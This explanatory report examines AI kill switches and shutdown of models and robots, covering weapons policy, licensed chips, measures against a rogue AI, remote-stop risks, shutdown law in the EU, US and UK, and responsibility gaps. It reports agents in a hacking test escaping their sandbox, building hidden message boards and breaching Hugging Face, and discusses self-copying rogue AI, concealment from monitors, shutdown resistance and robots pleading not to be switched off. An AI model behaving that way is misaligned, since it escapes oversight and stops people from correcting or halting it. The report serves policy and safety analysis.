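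Nobody can recall such a drone once it is out of radio contact. In the American and Ukrainian cases, a person had at least chosen the target beforehand, but civilians could arrive before the drone does. The people who built and sent the drone decided that finishing the mission mattered more than being able to stop it, so this is not a case of an AI resisting shutdown.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon that is out of contact can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. Like the tunnel robot, it has a permission that expires.

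The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It repeats a 2020 principle that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither provision ensures that an operator can communicate with a weapon in flight. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Only "operator-supervised" weapons have a person who monitors them and can intervene.

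The time and area limits also depend on the parts that enforce them. Jamming can disrupt the area limit by interfering with satellite navigation, but it doesn't affect an onboard clock. The directive asks for anti-tamper mechanisms to address interference by unauthorised parties, not targeting software that ignores its own limits. A separate timer that disarms the warhead would guard against both.

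Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without explaining what level is appropriate or who decides. It also notes that the 2023 text drops the word "shall", which indicates a legal obligation. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is a reasonable argument about judgement in general, but a rule on recall could be precise without much loss, for example by setting how long a weapon may continue after its last contact.

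The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

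International rules are further off. Parties to a UN arms convention took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts has met on the subject since 2016. The UN wanted a binding ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the modest progress partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons. The experts were still discussing a definition in a draft text in 2025.

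Inspectors would struggle to check a rule on recall. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator's decision before they strike. The same drone could be used as a supervised or an autonomous weapon, and an inspector who examined it on the ground might not find any difference.

### Fleets and copies

One AI model can run many machines, so one switch may stop them all. If the warehouse company cuts off the server that hosts its model, every robot that depends on the server halts once its last command expires. This is much faster than stopping 50 robots one by one with a remote, but it can leave all 50 in awkward places at once, as happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan. The switch's effectiveness also depends on where else the model, or another one, can run.

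| Where the AI runs | Effect of cutting off the server | What else the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the server | Every robot halts when its last command expires | Move any robot that is in the way |
| On the server, with a smaller backup model on each robot | The robots may continue on the backup | Stop each robot |
| On each robot | None | Stop each robot |
| On the server, with a copy elsewhere | The robots halt unless they accept commands from the copy | Change the robots' passwords and keys |

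A robot that runs its model onboard can still receive a stop order, but it will miss the order if it is out of range. The owner should keep the order in force so that each robot receives it on reconnecting. The order won't reach a robot that never reconnects, which is a good reason to give onboard models a permission to run that expires.

Copies are harder to stop. An AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains the file can run it on another suitable computer. The model can also do this itself if it has broken into such a computer. If defenders delete 990 of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week.

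Robots are easier to protect than the internet. A copy of the AI on a stranger's server can't move a warehouse robot unless the robot accepts its commands. If the owner changes the robot's access keys, the copy has to break in again or persuade somebody to let it in. Although the copy can duplicate itself in minutes, doing so doesn't give it another 50 kg robot with a two-hour battery. Cutting the robot off from every copy protects someone in the aisle from it as well as deleting all the copies would.

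### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". The authorities could cut off computing power to an AI running on these chips by withholding the license. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank wants them hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism built in.

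The licence acts as a keep-alive signal for a chip, and setting its length involves the same compromise as setting the robot's timeout. If each licence lasted 30 days, a chip would keep running for an average of 15 days after the authorities decided not to renew it. One-day licences would stop chips much sooner, but a day-long failure at the licensing office would halt every chip in the scheme.

Licences would be most useful when the authorities knew which chips an AI was using. Otherwise, to be sure of stopping it, they would have to refuse to renew everybody's licences, including those of hospitals and power companies. Chips sold before the scheme began would keep working. The less powerful processors inside a robot might also keep working, since the proposal concerns the most advanced chips. In the warehouse, withholding a licence would stop the planning model in the data centre but leave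 the robot's own motion control running.

### Last resorts against a rogue AI

If an AI had spread around the world and no licence scheme existed, governments would have to consider much cruder methods. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looks at three that the US might be able to use alone and at short notice.

**Nuclear explosions in space** would emit electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be better shielded than most electronics. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland US would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's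 land about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck power grids that people need, while shielded robots might survive.

**Shutting down the internet** could keep the AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. One option is to disable the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the US. But other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The largest network operators could instead withdraw the routes that data follow, but many of these companies are outside the US. Physically cutting every connection is impractical because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables,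 as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

**Releasing other AI programs** is the most targeted option. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. A hunter that people could reliably control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue AI, although it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. Vermeer suggests that the vermin would ideally have a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

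Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The AI programs look more promising but are highly speculative. Vermeer wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all to prevent one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in limiting what an AI could attack. The two sources are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study.

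The study's pessimistic conclusions apply only to an AI that has already spread everywhere. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. These would be enough for a warehouse owner to stop the robots if the owner knows which server runs them.

### A remote stop in the wrong hands

Anyone who controls a remote stop can also use it to do harm. In 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, tested whether a manufacturer could halt its buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes trials of a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch firm VDL in an isolated space inside a mountain.

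Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, and Yutong had access through a Romanian SIM card to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. The OECD's *Security Flaw in Chinese-Made Electric Buses Raises Remote Control Risks in Norway* (2025) lists a headline that puts the number of buses concerned at 850.

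Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses remotely. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company said software could not manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration. That doesn't fully answer Ruter, because a bus also stops when it loses battery power. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company also said it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that they don't affect vehicle control. This describes Yutong's practice, but Ruter was testing what the company's access would allow. Ruter did not report that anyone had used this access to stop a bus.

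According to ScandAsia, Yutong has legitimate access to the battery and power systems for maintenance, so this risk exists even without a secret kill switch. Any robot that its maker can update remotely may have a similar weakness, since an update can change whether the machine runs.

Outsiders can exploit remote access too. Security researchers have reported flaws in commercial legged robots that let a stranger within wireless range take control. An October 2026 Tom's Guide feature, *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, raises the possibility that AI worms, programs that spread by themselves, could reach cars and drones. An intruder with that much control could do worse than halt a machine, and might also disable its kill switch.

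Military buyers have responded by rejecting kill switches that outsiders control. The White House memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier that decides to cut off its system during a war, but it also prevents a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model from switching the model off. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, so the armed forces will need their own way to stop it.

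Ruter chose to control the connection. The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate it. Ruter can also delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reach the bus, but this would also hold up a genuine, urgent order to stop. Ruter expects this control to become harder as buses gain more automation and their systems become more integrated.

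The warehouse can limit the damage by restricting remote orders. The safety controller should accept an order to sit down and switch off, but never one to start, steer or change its settings. An intruder who stole the key could then block the aisles but couldn't drive a robot at anybody. Stopping a single robot should take one person's key, and stopping the whole fleet should take two, since a false order to the fleet would do far more harm. Staff in the aisles would still have their own remotes, which work without permission from head office.

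## Who decides to stop a machine, and what the law requires

Staff in the warehouse can stop a machine with their remotes without permission from head office, but somebody has to notice a problem and be willing to press the button. The decision to stop an AI model in a data centre may fall to a company's on-call engineers or to a government minister, who also needs legal authority.

### Noticing the problem

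OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The case is useful here because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of what its staff noticed and when. It is not evidence about shutdown resistance, since it was entirely digital and nobody tried to stop the agents until late on.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI meant them to work without internet access or contact with each other. They found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages and use the same server to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June alert that might have ended the episode.

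| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the package server with heavy traffic | Security staff investigated, later rebuilt the server and let testing resume |
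| 8 July | Built a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11 July | Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A second alert led staff to start stopping the tests |

OpenAI began to stop the tests twenty-two days after the alert that staff dismissed. Some people at the company had known about the messages since May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not realise what the message board was or why it mattered. Rebuilding the server accidentally wiped the board, and the agents soon made another.

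OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably true, but OpenAI improved the software knowing what had happened in this incident, so it might still miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

An alert also does nothing by itself. The June alert was right, but the test carried on because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, the test would have had to stop unless somebody could show that the alert was wrong. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it would have helped only if OpenAI had graded the June alert as one of them.

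The warehouse could apply the same principle but reverse the order, pausing the robot first and investigating afterwards. Suppose a supervisor in another city watches 20 robots and needs 20 seconds to open the right camera feed. A robot that keeps walking covers 26 metres in that time. If each alert pauses the robot instead, and the supervisor spends a minute checking each of 12 alerts a day, the pauses add up to 12 minutes a day. This would be an ordinary software pause that leaves the motors on, and the supervisor could lift it remotely. It would supplement the hardware stop.

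OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases. These would remove the delay and the person who might hesitate, but the monitor's mistakes would take effect immediately.

### Having the authority and the nerve

OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" with a kill switch. Mark Nitzberg said people may have to decide before they have all the information.

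EU law already partly settles who may stop a warehouse robot. Under the 1989 framework directive on workplace safety, workers who face serious and imminent danger and can't reach a superior must be able to take appropriate steps themselves. Their employer may not penalise them for it unless they acted carelessly. So a cleaner who sees somebody lying in the aisle and can't reach a superior can stop the robot without approval.

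People with the authority to switch off a machine may still not want to. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen published an experiment in which 85 people each planned a week's activities and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot, believing that this would help to improve it. The robot chatted in a friendly, human way with about half of them and behaved like a machine with the rest. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

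The robot begged 43 of the participants not to switch it off and said that it was afraid. Thirteen of them (30 per cent) left it on, a far higher share than in the group whose robot stayed silent. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, and others feared doing something wrong. Because the group was small, the true rate could be from about 19 to 45 per cent.

The rate in an emergency would probably be lower. Nobody in the experiment was in danger, the experimenter had offered a choice instead of giving an order, and leaving the robot on had no bad consequences. But the pattern of hesitation should worry the owner of an inspection robot. People hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly pleaded with them, although the researchers had expected the friendly robot to be harder to switch off. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with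 the impression people had already formed. A plea generated by a language model would be just as unexpected from a warehouse robot that has only ever reported gauge readings.

In an earlier experiment, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported in 2007 that people took about three times as long to switch off a robot that had been clever and agreeable in a game as one that had been neither. They hesitated even though the robot sat on a table and was plainly a machine. In the warehouse, the robot walks another 2.6 metres if someone hesitates for three seconds instead of one. The owner could reduce the delay by limiting the robot's speech near people to plain warnings, such as that someone is standing under a load, and by training staff to stop the robot before listening to it.

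### When stopping is a nuisance

Pity is probably a much rarer obstacle to stopping a machine than inconvenience. In 2006 the HVBG, an association of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, published a study of how often people tamper with machine guards. Safety specialists estimated for the study that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time, and that tampering caused about a quarter of the accidents on these machines. The figures are old and weren't based on inspections, but they come from people who knew the machines well.

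Workers mostly bypass a guard to get the job done. A guard that stops the machine every time somebody clears a jam slows the work, and the employer may notice the lost output before noticing that the guard is missing. ISO 14119, the standard for guards that stop a machine when someone opens them, now requires designers to assess what would tempt people to bypass them. The same assessment would be useful for an AI kill switch, because staff will put off stopping a warehouse robot if restarting it takes a ten-minute walk and a form.

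Companies' incentives are no better. Vermeer told Hall that they are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a needless stop costs the warehouse company €200 in missed inspections and an injury costs it €400,000. The company should want a stop whenever the chance of an injury is above 1 in 2,000. But if the shift supervisor takes the full blame for each needless stop and only a tenth of the blame for an injury, since others will share it, the supervisor has reason to stop the robot only when the chance is above 1 in 200. The robot therefore keeps walking when the chance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, although the company would want it stopped.

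Companies do sometimes accept the cost of stopping. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. But by then the damage was public and state attorneys general had begun to ask questions. The owner of a robot fleet can improve the incentives at less expense by never penalising anyone for a needless stop, and lawmakers can improve them by taking away some of the choice about whether to stop.

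### What European law requires of the robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Robots placed on the market before that date fall under the old directive, which already requires an emergency stop on most machines.

The regulation's safety requirements cover several of the problems that an AI creates:

- The emergency stop must be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
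- Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- A machine that changes its own behaviour through learning must keep to its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference by third parties.

The rule on stop commands nearly bans shutdown resistance. Of the warehouse robot's four stops, the wireless remote wired to the safety controller meets the rule most clearly. Asking the AI model to stop doesn't meet it, and neither does a button whose software the model can rewrite. But the rule applies only once someone gives a stop command. A robot doesn't break it by keeping away from the technician or telling staff that all is well, because neither prevents a command from taking effect. The requirement on malicious interference has a similar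 gap, because it was written with outside attackers in mind and the robot's own AI is not a third party.

The regulation also requires mobile machines that work without a driver to have a supervisory function. This must let a person receive information remotely, including warnings of danger, and stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive, which rules out a night patrol of the warehouse with the monitoring system switched off. The requirement does not guarantee that the supervisor will notice a problem, since they may be asleep or watching the wrong one of 20 screens.

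Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act together come closer than any machinery rule to requiring a person who can notice a problem and decide whether to stop the machine. Under Article 14, the developer of a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can monitor it, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its decisions and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

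The two articles may not apply to the inspection robot, though. AI in a machine counts as high-risk mainly when it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A model that only chooses which gauge to photograph doesn't qualify. If the manufacturer let a neural network decide when the robot should stop for people, the robot would face the stricter assessment, so keeping AI out of the stop function is easier legally as well as technically.

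The Act originally applied these duties to AI in products from August 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028 for products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They also agreed to regulate AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act directly. The European Commission can add requirements to that regulation. Until such requirements apply, European law has fairly strict rules for a robot's stop button but few for an AI model that may resist being shut down.

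### The American bill

In the United States, the government has already shut down AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic can't check the nationality of all its users. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. If a warehouse's robots had depended on one of those models for planning, they would have lost it too, even though the order had nothing to do with robots.

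The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would supply some rules. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

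The bill would apply only to very large developers and models. To be covered, a model must have been developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Its developer must offer it to others, for example as an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The homeland security secretary would update these definitions every year. Covered developers would have to be able to stop their model from running and cut off access for particular users or everyone, and they would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days.

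Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal and changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

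Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. If the warehouse robot's model disabled a stop button and nobody got hurt, the developer might still have to report it. The text is unclear because the instruction has to be to shut down the "covered technology", and a technician who presses the remote may want to stop one robot, not the model behind it. But the bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously using AI, so a robot could plausibly count.

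The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for experiments like Palisade's, where researchers deliberately provoke a model and would otherwise have to report each success. But it also leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover the incident, even though it damaged an outsider. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could close the gap by ending the exclusion once a model affects systems outside the test.

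After a covered incident, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a mistaken order could last a week before the request was decided. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

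Breaking an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum fine, 25 days of defiance would cost a company that only just met the revenue threshold a year's income from the model. A company that fixed a minor or technical breach within 30 days would pay nothing.

The bill would not require a stop button on the inspection robot, because it sets no requirements for motor drives, safety controllers or remotes. The warehouse company would have no duties because it doesn't sell access to a large model. The bill would affect the robot only through the model's developer. If the developer were ordered to shut down the model, the robot would halt only once its last command expired. The bill also requires the secretary to consider having developers switch dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That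 would keep robots from stopping in awkward places, but only if the backup didn't share the fault.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Some British legislators want a broader power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services and data centres. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a version in the House of Lords. Its text is in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments dated 21 August.

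| | US bill | Lords amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Homeland security secretary | Secretary of state |
| What they could stop | Large models from large developers | Data centres, and AI systems in wide use |
| When | After a covered incident | When there are reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise important networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
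| Preparation | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down the model, as set by later rules | Shutdown equipment, secure channels to the government and regular exercises |
| Reporting to legislators | Report, with no deadline | Report within seven days, then a debate |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

The British amendment would let a minister act before a catastrophe, whereas an American order would have to wait for an incident. The amendment's requirement for regular exercises is also valuable, because a shutdown procedure nobody has practised is hard to trust. However, its criminal penalty is for failing to meet the duties to prepare. Ministers would themselves enforce a stop by closing premises or turning systems off, and an operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

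The amendment covers AI systems that influence "a physical or virtual environment", so it could apply to a model that controls robots. A single warehouse robot would not cause an emergency on this scale, but a model controlling thousands of robots in ports and hospitals might. In that case, a minister could order the data centre running the model to shut down.

Kidron also proposed "red lines", one of which is evading human oversight or shutdown. Before release in the UK, developers of AI services covered by the bill would have to demonstrate that their products can't cross these lines, and Britain's AI Security Institute would assess each product. The rule is attractive but probably impossible to satisfy, given how much measured rates of shutdown resistance change with the wording of an instruction. A developer can show that a model complied in thousands of tests, but that doesn't show that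 the model can't resist shutdown.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government reasoned that a ban within Britain would achieve little while other countries could still build or offer the same models, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites a BBC report.

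This is a good objection to relying on the power against an AI that runs abroad, but a weak one to having the power at all. Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI, points to attacks launched from data centres in Britain, which a British order could stop. The government's case is even weaker for robots, because a robot that might hurt someone in Britain is physically there, whatever happens to copies of its model in other countries.

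In October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, saying the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A minister would need such powers to find out about a danger before ordering any shutdown.

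Smith complains that the clause arrived at the last stage for substantial changes, with a debate on 26 October probably the only chance to examine it. Smith also worries that stricter rules will delay Britain's access to foreign models, and cites research that 7 per cent of model releases already reached the UK later than the US or not at all. A model's developer could come under the new rules as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used the model. The British government might therefore have power over the developer of an inspection robot's model if the robot worked at a power station, but would not if it worked in a furniture warehouse.

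### Arguments over emergency orders

The American sponsors argue that nothing currently requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. It presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The bill probably addresses neither. The break-in happened during a test, which the bill excludes. Commerce acted against Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, and the bill does not count an ability alone as a covered incident.

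Supporters also describe the emergency power as broader than it is. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions credible risk only in the passage on what abilities companies might have to maintain. The secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. If the sponsors want the government to be able to stop a system before it causes harm, they will have to amend the bill.

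Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This may well be true of robots, since few warehouses would buy one without an emergency stop. The argument fits less well with Vermeer's point about incentives, because a company still loses money each time it shuts a system down, even if customers value its ability to do so.

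In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They wrote amid public alarm about AI; in one poll, half of American adults said its development should pause.

The complaint is only partly fair to the House bill. The bill is clear about who decides, though one could dispute whether a single cabinet secretary should. The criticism has more force on the question of what an order shuts off. "Shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model, every service built on it or every copy the company runs, and a warehouse operator would want to know which before buying 50 robots. The bill is weakest on when the secretary can order a shutdown. A trivial act of concealment and a disaster that kills ten people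 both count as covered incidents, so the limits on the secretary's power depend almost entirely on how the secretary and the courts interpret the word "proportionate". Setting a minimum level of harm for a full shutdown, with milder measures below it, would answer much of this objection.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues instead that a mandatory kill switch would deliberately build a weakness into American AI agents and alert attackers to it. The article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that the analogy has limits, since the chip exposed private messages.

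Unlike the Clipper Chip, which gave the government its own way in, the House bill would have the government send an order that the company carries out with its own controls. Any company that runs a model on its own servers already has such controls in some form. An attacker who took them over could halt the model and every robot waiting for its instructions. The company would therefore have to protect the controls well, since removing them would leave it unable to stop its own model.

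## Who is responsible when a machine acts alone

Rules on emergency stops and shutdown orders aim to prevent harm. When they fail and a machine injures somebody, people want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean three different things.

Suppose a warehouse robot walks into a visitor kneeling in an aisle and breaks their wrist. The robot is causally responsible because its movement caused the injury, but a falling crate could be responsible in the same way. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame, and legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that nobody could fairly blame it for, and a manager may behave badly without breaking any law.

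### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the operator should expect. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This division no longer works if the machine changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Neither Sony nor the child's parents told it to gallop.

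Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and Sparrow asks whom to put on trial. The argument that the two philosophers share has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a machine that learns and chooses for itself lack that control and foresight.
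3. The people who use the machine lack them too.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame.

Few people would dispute the premise about machines, at least for now. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, but thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. A robot that could suffer in that way would also have a claim on our concern, so removing its battery would need a better justification than switching off a lathe.

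The premises about makers and users are much weaker. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, even though they can't predict it. The owner of a warehouse robot may not know which aisle it will take, but can easily foresee that a 50 kg machine might walk into somebody.

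Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for what simple weapons do. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, for example, answers for the shells that land off target. He thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, and compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to deserve blame. The comparison arguably works against him, since most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle for what the children do. Sparrow allows that an army could hold the commanding officer responsible, but considers this unfair to the officer. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

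### Replies to the argument

Nyholm denies that today's robots act alone. When an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, the child may hold the gun and do most of the work, but we blame the adult. A robot likewise pursues goals that people have set, under the supervision of people who can stop or update it. To decide which of these people bears the most responsibility, Nyholm suggests looking at who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works.

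Nyholm admits that a real responsibility gap could open if people were unable to turn a machine off. Shutdown resistance can create that situation. If the AI has disabled the stop, the technician holding the remote no longer supervises the robot in any useful sense, so Nyholm's reason for blaming the technician no longer applies. Whoever put the robot to work with a stop it could disable may still deserve blame.

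Other philosophers doubt that "collaboration" is the right word. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise current AI but denies that supervision makes it their partner. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that gaps remain when several people are involved but don't share a project. The warehouse fits this description. The company that built the robot, the developer of its AI model and the owner may never have discussed how the three parts fit together, and each may have assumed that another had checked the stop.

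Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that any responsibility gap must be narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. An engineer who deploys an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify the risks is negligent, and the vehicle's autonomy is no excuse. Deploying it despite knowing that the risk was high would be worse, and intending the harm would be worse still. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to describe such a case and explain why it would matter. People would still face blame, compensation claims and punishment for carelessness, so they would still have reason to be careful.

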